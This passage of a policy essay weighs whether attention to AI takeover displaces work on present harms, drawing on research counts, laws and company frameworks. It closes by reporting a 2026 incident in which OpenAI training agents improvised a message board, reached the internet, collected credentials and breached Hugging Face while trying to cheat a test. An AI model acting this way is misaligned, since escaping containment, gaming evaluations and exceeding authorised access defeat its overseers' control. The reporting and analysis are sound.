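Critics have to show both that post-deployment research is scarce and that researchers neglected it because they were working on hypothetical AI. The subjects of safety papers give little evidence for the second claim.

Three subjects account for 72% of Silva's safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, makes up 35%. Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it fails, makes up 19%. Alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as people want, makes up 18%. Researchers generally do this work on existing models, many of which are on sale. If a laboratory researcher discovers that an oddly worded question gets a popular chatbot to explain how to make a poison, the researcher has found a fault in a current product.

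Control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities and biological risk are closer to the takeover stories. Silva found a total of 28 papers on these four topics, or 1.3% of safety research. Only two were about control, which aims to keep an AI safe to use even if it is working against the people who run it.

The mathematical study of ideal goal-seeking agents, known as agent foundations, is closer still to Yudkowsky's early concerns. Silva found six papers on it in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because there were tens of times more safety papers overall in 2025.

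Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reached a similar conclusion about earlier research. They searched two databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added others by following citations from 11 influential works. After reading the candidates, they kept 383 papers from before November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, which included some papers on containing a malevolent superintelligence. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of the 383 proposed or tested a practical remedy, and that "only a very small fraction" dealt explicitly with extinction.

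Kasirzadeh warns in the same article that a narrow focus on extinction can crowd out other approaches. Her review contains no evidence that this had happened in peer-reviewed research by 2023. Her warning is better supported if it is about how politicians and newspapers describe AI safety, since they may overlook the engineers who make up most of the field.

The review's search terms probably made safety research look more practical than a narrower definition would have. "Robust" is a common word in engineering, and many of the papers it matches would fall under reliability in Silva's scheme. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers too specific to one application. This could have ruled out a study of how nurses use one hospital's triage software, so the review doesn't reliably show how much research on deployed AI exists. They acknowledge a different gap, which is that they left out most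 preprints and online forums such as LessWrong, where people discuss takeover far more than in journals.

Their next study filled part of that gap. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, all published by July 2025. This time the safety papers included preprints from 35 research organisations and groups. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, were among them, so worries about a lone superintelligence had a good chance of appearing. One of the two researchers read each paper's title and abstract and gave it up to three labels for the risks it addressed and the remedies it proposed.

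| Label | Times applied |
|---|---|
| Poor choices in designing a model | 282 |
| Coping with unfamiliar data | 217 |
| Instrumental goals | 120 |
| Deployment and testing in the real world | 60 |
| Monitoring after deployment | 50 |
| Recursive self-improvement | 37 |
| Resistance to being shut down | 34 |
| Limits on the tools an AI can use | 5 |

Instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, help with almost any other aim and are central to most arguments that an AI would try to take over. The instrumental goals label was used 120 times, so fear of takeover is a real part of the field. But recursive self-improvement, which drives Good's and Bostrom's scenarios, was labeled less often than monitoring after deployment. Limiting an AI's tools, about the closest label to containment, appears only five times. Ordinary engineering problems are far more common than any of these.

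One person assigned the labels, and nobody checked them independently. The two samples are almost the same size because of how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled them, so their sizes don't show which field is bigger. The study also omits forum posts. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which companies describe their tests of a new model, and Silva left out all industry reports. Work on dangerous capabilities and containment often appears there, so all of these counts may understate it.

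A paper's subject also does not reveal why someone wrote it. A researcher might study how today's chatbots work internally as practice for one day detecting a deceptive superintelligence. If she entered the field after reading Bostrom, the story changed what she works on, but nothing in her papers would show it. The distraction charge is therefore more plausible when critics aim it at all work on the model, not just at containment. That broader charge fits Silva's finding that 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

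Whether a new safety researcher is a loss to the study of present harms also depends on what she would have done otherwise. About 95% of the papers in Silva's 2020 sample were mainly about neither safety nor ethics. If she would otherwise have been trying to make models faster, the study of present harms loses nothing. People drawn to safety may be unusually concerned about society, which would make them more likely than the average computer scientist to choose ethics instead, but counts of papers can't show how many would have done so.

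### Two fields that rarely meet

Another way to look for competition between safety and ethics is to check whether the same people work on both. Roytburg and Miller mapped who had co-written papers and found that 83% of collaborations were within one field. They describe the distraction charge as one of the tensions behind this separation but do not assess whether it is true.

The division is less sharp than the 83% suggests. Among authors with at least two papers in the collection, Roytburg and Miller classed 51% as mixed because their papers used keywords from both lists. They emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two camps, but the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the labels at random. Most of that concentration therefore comes from the structure of the network rather than from the divide. Ethics researchers are also poorly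 connected to one another. Chains of up to five collaborations link 15% of pairs within ethics, compared with 17% of pairs between ethics and safety.

For their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to read the full texts of AI ethics and AI safety papers and score how seriously each engaged with the other field. By its scores, 95% barely did. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. The quarrel familiar from newspapers and social media was almost absent from the research papers. Only 32 set out to reject the other field's approach, 26 of them from ethics, including one that called loss of control "an extremely premature set of concerns".

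This separation is evidence against one version of crowding out, in which established ethics researchers leave their subject for safety. If many had moved, the networks should show many authors who published first on ethics and then on safety, and the two fields should have more co-authors in common. The fields could still be competing for newcomers, because a student who chose safety at the start of her career would appear in these networks only as a safety researcher.

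Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also compared the wording of the two fields' abstracts and found that safety papers had become more like ethics papers over the years. One would not expect this if safety researchers were drifting towards hypothetical machines. But they point out that AI writing tools could be making all papers sound alike, so the finding may not mean much.

### Commercial incentives and missing data

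Strauss and colleagues blame the shortage of post-deployment research on both commercial incentives and existential-risk thinking. They trace research on alignment and evaluation back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who, they argue, saw the model itself as the source of danger. They say this outlook spread through the companies and then into universities. They give the example of OpenAI, which early on studied how people misused its models in practice but later turned towards existential risk and profitable products. This history may be accurate, but they do not test whether the ideas caused the change, and the pursuit of profitable products could explain it alone.

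Companies have a reason not to publish research on the harm their products do. Parents have sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots, which play fictional characters, encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. If such a company published a study showing that its chatbot made lonely users dependent, it would give plaintiffs evidence. Interpretability research carries little of that risk, and alignment research may even improve the product. Companies would therefore have reason to prefer these topics even if they had never heard warnings of an AI takeover.

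Companies may also know more than they publish. Strauss and colleagues found that several institutions published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. The fall was especially steep at Google DeepMind, and they cite reporting that the company was holding back research for competitive reasons. Businesses also watch their own products closely, at least to keep them working. The lack of published post-deployment research does not prove that nobody is doing any.

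Only 6% of university papers dealt with high-risk uses, even though universities have no product to protect. The likely obstacle is a lack of data. A company can see what its users ask, how the model answers and what goes wrong, while outsiders have to rely on incidents that reach the press and the few publicly released collections of chats. Even Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations while protecting privacy, covered people using its app but not business customers who build the model into their own software. Those customers are the most likely to be running such a system in a bank or a hospital.

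Studying a model, by contrast, takes little time or money. Anyone with a few GPUs can download an open model, run it through a standard set of questions and score the answers automatically. This makes it an easier choice for a doctoral student who needs to publish within a year.

These two explanations complement each other. Universities have good reasons to publish but lack the data, which only the companies have, and the companies have good reasons not to publish. Both explanations could be true even if stories of a lone AI taking over had distracted no one.

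Silva's figures allow a rough check of the stories' effect. Ethics researchers are probably the people in AI least influenced by takeover stories, and some reject them outright, yet fewer than 5% of their papers drew on deployed systems. Something other than the stories must be keeping that share low, and lack of access is the obvious explanation. If safety researchers had used deployed systems as often as ethics researchers did, they would have produced about 105 such papers in six years instead of 17. Takeover stories might explain some of that difference, but so might Silva's decision to count most research on deployed systems as ethics.

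Two comparisons would test the explanations better. The first is whether companies whose leaders fear a takeover publish less on AI in use than companies whose leaders do not. If commercial incentives are the main cause, the two groups should publish similar amounts. Strauss and colleagues had papers from five companies but did not break down the high-risk subjects this way. The second would compare research by who paid for it, since funding could influence both which subjects researchers choose and which stories they take seriously. None of the five studies examined funding.

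The other comparison would become possible if companies opened up their data. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give outside researchers secure, privacy-protected access to records of how their systems behave in use, with auditors and regulators able to see more than academics. In return, companies would receive some legal protection, much as American banks do when they report suspicious transactions. If many researchers then began to study deployed AI, that would show that lack of access had been the main obstacle. If they went on studying models in isolation, critics would have a much stronger case that researchers do so because of their ideas about where the danger lies.

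## What laws and company safety rules are aimed at

Laws have to specify what they apply to, so they show more clearly than research papers where governments think the danger lies. Some AI rules apply once a model passes a threshold of ability, or of the computing power used to train it, which officials treat as a rough measure of ability. Others apply when a company releases a model or starts using it internally, or when anyone uses AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing job applicants.

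No law can bind an AI that has already escaped, so in the table a measure counts as covering a lone AI if it requires or helps people to prevent, detect or resist an escape. A measure counts as covering an integrated system if it limits what people let the AI do or requires someone to check how the AI uses its access.

| Measure | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | Lone AI | Integrated system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
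| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Applies from December 2027 | Use | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | In force | Ability and release | Yes | Partly |
| EU ban on AI for sexual deepfakes | In force | Use | No | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | In force; New York's from January 2027 | Ability, release and internal use | Yes | Partly |
| California's companion chatbot law | In force | Use | No | No |
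| Utah's AI prescribing pilot | Running | Use | No | Yes |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary for developers | Ability, before release | Partly | Partly |
| US export-control directive of June 2026 | Lifted | Ability and who has access | No | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Ability, release and internal use | Yes | Partly |
| AI companies' safety frameworks | Voluntary | Ability | Yes | Partly |

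Only three of the ten clearly govern what an integrated system may do. One has not yet taken effect, one covers acne treatments in one state, and the third was an emergency order that lasted 18 days. The critics are right that there is little law in this area, whatever the reason.

### Europe's two timetables

The EU AI Act covers both particular uses of AI and generative models. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI by what people use it for. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to cover generative models too after ChatGPT appeared.

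The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A company that sells an AI for one of these uses has to manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the AI has to appoint competent people to oversee it. This is the closest thing in the table to a general rule for integrated systems, but it exempts military and national-security uses, such as an AI that picks targets for an army.

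These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. The law postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Makers of AI built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

The duties on general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, and the Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The strictest duties apply to models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Examples in the Act's preamble include models copying themselves, interfering with critical infrastructure and discriminating against people. Developers can show that they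 comply by following a code of practice, which requires them always to consider four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

A developer in the EU now has legal duties concerning an AI that escapes, while a bank that uses AI to refuse loans has another year before its duties under the Act begin. The official reasons for the delay have nothing to do with escape, though the contrast fits the critics' argument well. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the aims as simpler rules, a lighter regulatory burden and fixes for implementation problems. The technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were running late. A very large number of businesses faced the high-risk duties and had reason to ask for more time, whereas only a few developers train models above the threshold.

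The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It shows that legislators had not lost interest in present harms. But they postponed supervision of every employer's hiring software, which is much harder than banning a repellent product.

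### California and New York

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they deal with catastrophic risk. The framework must also cover the developer's internal use of its models and the security of models it has not released, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

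The law therefore covers the part of the Sable story that happens before Galvanic releases anything. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But Sable forms its plan in a single 16-hour run. Legislators also weakened the bill before it passed. A later analysis by the Legislature shows that they made the summaries confidential, removed the underlying assessments from the public disclosure rules and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million fine is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue.

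SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also requires a single incident, but a federal draft of June 2026 omitted that condition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The difference matters for the gradual ruin that Kasirzadeh describes. If an AI's bad advice killed 60 patients in 60 hospitals, one at a time, the state laws might not count the deaths as a catastrophe, while the federal wording could.

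However, both state laws require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but the federal draft did not. The states' definitions are therefore closer to the plots of takeover stories.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted using a model inside the company as "deploying" it, except for training and testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

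Both laws bind the developer. If a bank lets a frontier model move customers' money without supervision, the bank has broken neither of them.

### Laws on particular uses

The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes two tracks of state legislation, one for frontier models and one for uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. By the end of 2025, legislators in all 50 states had introduced AI bills, according to GovCIO's *White House Order Creates Voluntary AI Framework for Developers*.

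Two weeks after he signed SB 53, Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children every three hours to take a break. Congress has not yet enacted a law regulating frontier models, but in May 2025 it enacted one on deepfakes. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint.

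US deepfake and chatbot laws cover what an AI shows or tells people, but they hardly address how much authority an organisation may give it. A company could comply with all of them and still let an AI run its payroll with nobody checking. Legislators can therefore pay close attention to present harms and still neglect AI built into an organisation's operations. Critics who treat these two issues as one greatly overstate or understate the strength of the law on AI in use, depending on which they count.

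Utah's pilot does address how much an AI may decide without a physician. In October 2026 Becker's Hospital Review reported, in "Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions", that the state had let an AI from Nolla Health write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

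This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that a system should prove itself on minor decisions first. If the AI makes no serious mistake with 100 patients, its true error rate could still be about 3%, because a system with that rate has a 5% chance of getting through 100 cases without an error (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 500 cases without a serious mistake, the corresponding figure is 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for acne cream but would be far too high for a drug that can kill, so a pilot that moved on to riskier medicines would need many more supervised patients at each stage.

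### Washington in 2026

Federal policy changed in 2026 because of what an existing model could do. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented ability in cyberattack and defence. Until then, the Trump administration had mostly dismissed worries about AI and national security and concentrated on overriding state safety laws.

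On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based only on their cyber ability. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

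Much of the order is about protecting the possible victims of an attack. It instructs agencies to strengthen federal computer systems and to make security tools available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. In 2021, Sotos similarly argued for protecting the systems that a dangerous mind would need to use. Fixing security holes makes a hospital safer from criminals, an escaped AI and another company's badly supervised agent, so nobody has to decide which threat is most realistic before paying for the repairs.

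The government soon went beyond voluntary measures. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer to comply, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the ban on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to the Foreign Policy In Focus article *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026).

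The ban worked because customers depended on Anthropic for access. It would not have stopped a copy running on stolen hardware. The ban also showed that withdrawing a deployed AI is a blunt measure, since every customer lost the models over a concern about one kind of use.

Four days before the ban, Heath (2026) warned in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. By October the government had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and it was unclear which models the framework covered. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.

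In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

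*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. It would also let the government limit how fast a model's abilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, in effect letting it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect.

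The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could matter most for integrated systems, because it would still apply after a model is deployed. If a shipping company's AI agent broke into a supplier's computers unprompted, the developer would be liable, which gives developers a reason to care about what their customers' agents do. But the shipping company might become less careful about the permissions it grants unless it also had to pay part of the damages.

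In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs argued for legislation by describing AI escape as something that has already happened, complaining that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Legislators are also addressing self-improvement. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

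### What AI companies list as dangerous

The large AI companies have written their own safety rules, which name the abilities that would lead them to add safeguards to a model or hold it back. The first versions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included something close to the story of a lone AI taking over.

| Company | First version | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023: early signs of self-replication would trigger stricter safeguards | October 2024: general autonomy triggers further tests; automating AI research triggers stricter safeguards |
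| OpenAI | December 2023: "model autonomy", which included escaping, gaining resources and self-improvement | April 2025: self-improvement remains a main category; self-replication moves to a list for further study |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: gaining resources and running copies of itself on rented hardware | February 2025: this threshold goes; a new one covers the ability to undermine human control |

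Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold closely resembles the middle of the Sable plot, so ideas from these stories, or from the research tradition behind them, shaped company rules. But within two years all three companies had downgraded self-replication or removed it from their rules, and had kept or added automated AI research as a separate danger. An AI that automates research is an integrated system, since it works on the company's own computers with the company's permission.

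Companies' safety frameworks still start from what a model can do. None has a threshold for a customer putting a model in charge of a power grid. Companies deal with customers' conduct mainly through separate usage policies. OpenAI's framework listed persuasion among the four main dangers in 2023, but in 2025 the company moved it to its usage policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

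Developers have a practical reason to write rules about a model's abilities, because they cannot foresee everything customers will do with it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary safety standards begin with a product's intended use and operating environment. These are easy to specify for an infusion pump, but a general-purpose model may sort one customer's email and write another's control software. The paper also found that most formal standards for managing AI risk deal with narrow systems and predate frontier models, so in this area the official documents neglect frontier AI.

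Competition has since weakened the company rules. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training of more capable models if its safeguards were not ready, partly because rivals had not made the same promise.

### Did rules on AI in use stall?

If attention to frontier models crowds out rules on AI already in use, those rules should stall when rules on frontier models advance. If governments are instead more willing to regulate in some years than in others, both kinds of rules should advance or be rolled back at the same time.

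| Event | Frontier models | AI in use |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Advanced | Advanced |
| California, 2024 | Blocked | Advanced |
| Repeal of that US order, January 2025 | Reversed | Reversed |
| UK institute's new remit, February 2025 | Kept | Bias dropped, crime added |
| California, 2025 | Advanced | Chatbot rules advanced, workplace rules blocked |
| EU Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Kept | Main duties delayed, new bans added |

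The six events in the table are a selection and too few to settle the question, but their order and the reasons officials gave add some detail.

Critics' first big example was the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth with democracy, civil rights and fairness. In an open letter, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and digital rights groups, called the summit a missed opportunity and complained that it shut out the people most affected by AI. The organisers had said beforehand that they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought national governments and existing international bodies could handle better.

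The summit spent more time on catastrophe than on AI already in use, but it is harder to find a British law on those existing systems that it displaced. In March 2023, two months before the statement on extinction, the government had announced that it would leave AI to existing regulators and not legislate for the time being. Ministers justified this by the need to encourage innovation.

The UK institute is a better example for the critics because it has a fixed staff. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on catastrophic dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. That meant dropping a present harm, but the institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms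 too. The announcement came three days after Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign a declaration on "inclusive" AI at a summit in Paris. A wish to stay close to the United States seems at least as likely a cause as fear of an AI takeover.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe. Like critics of the focus on catastrophe, he objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. That month he also signed 17 other AI bills, several of them on deepfakes, so attention to catastrophe had not stopped the legislature from passing those.

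Partly because of the dispute over SB 1047, later state bills relied more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SB 53 came out of that shift. Newsom signed it the same autumn he vetoed a bill on employers' use of AI to discipline and dismiss workers, which was much closer to a rule for integrated systems than the chatbot law was. His stated objection was that the bill would burden businesses that use harmless software, and he could have made the same objection if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never written about AI. The two decisions alone therefore don't show that stories of an AI takeover drew attention away from AI already in use.

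### Competitiveness and lobbying

President Biden's order of October 2023 covered tests of powerful models as well as bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. According to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, Trump revoked it in January 2025, signalling a lighter approach. The revocation ended the rules on model testing along with those on the other issues.

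Later that year, Senate Republicans tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years and to make broadband funding depend on compliance, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. It would have affected state laws on both chatbots and frontier models.

In May 2026, Trump said he had called off the signing of an earlier version of his executive order because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China (Fortune, 2026). Fear of losing such a lead can block a rule on hiring software as easily as a rule on superintelligence.

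Companies have also spent heavily against rules for frontier AI. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include investors and executives in the AI industry, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. This spending is hard to explain if industry wanted the public to worry about runaway AI so that officials would leave present products alone.

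Crowding out would be easy to see in legal texts if Congress passed a weak law on frontier models that cancelled state laws on AI already in use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of June 2026, would have overridden some state laws for three years. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group concerned with catastrophic risk, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed overriding state laws. He said in a report carried by ArcaMax that states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

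The draft would have left laws on companion chatbots alone, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. It mainly threatened state laws on frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte's office announced its successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That bill also generally preserved states' authority over how people deploy and use AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Hashim and colleagues report that by December, none of the three main bills would have overridden stronger state laws of any kind.

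Bills on particular uses of AI were already doing badly in Congress before frontier models took over the agenda. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), from February, lists a bill against AI scams and another on officials' use of AI-generated content, neither of which had moved past introduction. Mythos appeared two months later, so it did not cause Congress to start neglecting these bills, though Congress may have neglected them more since.

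The groups that lobby for frontier rules do put some measures ahead of others. In September 2026 Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports joined the Future of Life Institute and others in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). As a minimum, they asked for binding standards and independent tests of advanced models before internal and external deployment. They mentioned child safety rules for chatbots among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The two camps can evidently work together. But if a busy Senate adopted only the minimum, the chatbot rules would have to wait, and this is probably the most realistic way for concern about catastrophe to delay other rules.

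### Searches and grants

Warnings of extinction suddenly filled the news in spring 2023, so a fall in support for work on present harms might have shown up then. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright were higher after the warnings than between ChatGPT's launch and the warnings, but this is weak evidence because interest in AI of every kind was growing. After an adjustment for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of about 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other topics showed no clear relation in either direction.

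Grants to groups that work on present harms also rose. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, or about $114,000 and $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so Ford may have decided on some of these grants before the warnings. The figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding for these two groups, but not a slow shift.

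Later figures don't show a slow shift either. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. In October 2025, a group of ten, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years for Humanity AI, a programme on subjects such as democracy, education and work. That is $100 million a year if they spend it evenly.

On the other side, the UK institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of research on catastrophic AI risk, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single call. Much of this was new money. The UK government had no comparable AI ethics body to cut, and Open Philanthropy's founders made reducing catastrophic risks one of their main aims long before ChatGPT. If neither would otherwise have paid for studies of hiring software,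 their spending took nothing away from those studies.

AI specialists are scarcer than grants, so new institutes that test frontier models may still leave other regulators short of them. Researchers could check this by using staff records to compare how many AI specialists each regulator had before and after the institutes opened, and to see where those who left went.

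## What AI systems in use have done

A regulator's loss of AI specialists to a frontier-testing institute matters only if the systems they would have watched can do serious damage. Several cases from 2026 help to establish whether they can, and show which safeguards would have worked. In some, an AI used access that people had given it, while in others it took access by getting past a technical barrier or using passwords it had found. Containment can stop an AI from taking access, but preventing the misuse of access that its owner granted requires rules on its use.

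The table gives a judgement on each main case, based on public accounts that are sometimes incomplete.

| Case in 2026 | Access | Would tighter containment have helped? | Would rules on use have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Taken | Yes | Hardly |
| Medicare portal breach | Web access probably given, the rest taken | Yes | Partly |
| Developers' deleted files | Given | No | Yes |
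| Binance theft | Given, then hijacked by thieves | No | Probably |
| Strike on a school in Minab | Given | No | Probably, whatever part the AI played |
| Wrong answers about voting | None needed | No | Yes |

### Breaking out of a test

OpenAI has published a detailed record of its own agents misbehaving. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases by 16 October, the earliest from January and most from May or June. OpenAI considers the breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, the most severe unauthorised activity it has found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

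OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how it happened. In May and June the company was training research models it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, many with no internet access and no permitted way to contact one another. But all the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software, and on 12 May one of them left a note there asking the others about a missing file. Agents began to use the service as a message board. Two weeks later, one found a way to reach the internet through it.

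A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a service outage in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted a set of cybersecurity tests with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents.

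The agents were trying to cheat on a test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents already had the right answer but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

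Much of this resembles the escape stories. Agents without outside access gained it and pooled their work across tests that OpenAI meant to keep separate. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might help the group, as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. Some continued to attack another company after noting in their written reasoning that doing so was probably unauthorised.

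Experts told Fortune in July that the incident was far from the worst kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and the agents were not pursuing a goal of their own choosing. OpenAI reported in August that some agents had drifted from the goal they were given, which complicates the second point. But the agents depended on OpenAI's hardware throughout, and the company could stop the tests and lock away the model. The agents also did not improve themselves in the way Good and Yudkowsky described. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the incident as an example of a failure that did not come from an agent changing itself.

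Tighter containment would have prevented the breach, and it is a large part of OpenAI's response. The company is isolating its test computers more strictly and restricting their internet access, and is also doing more monitoring and alignment work. Rules about how a bank or hospital uses AI would have made no difference, because no customer was involved. Containment was therefore needed for at least one machine that already exists, contrary to critics who say it is only for machines nobody has built. Those critics could fairly reply that a model being tested in a laboratory is hardly what they mean by AI in use.

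### Research tasks that went too far

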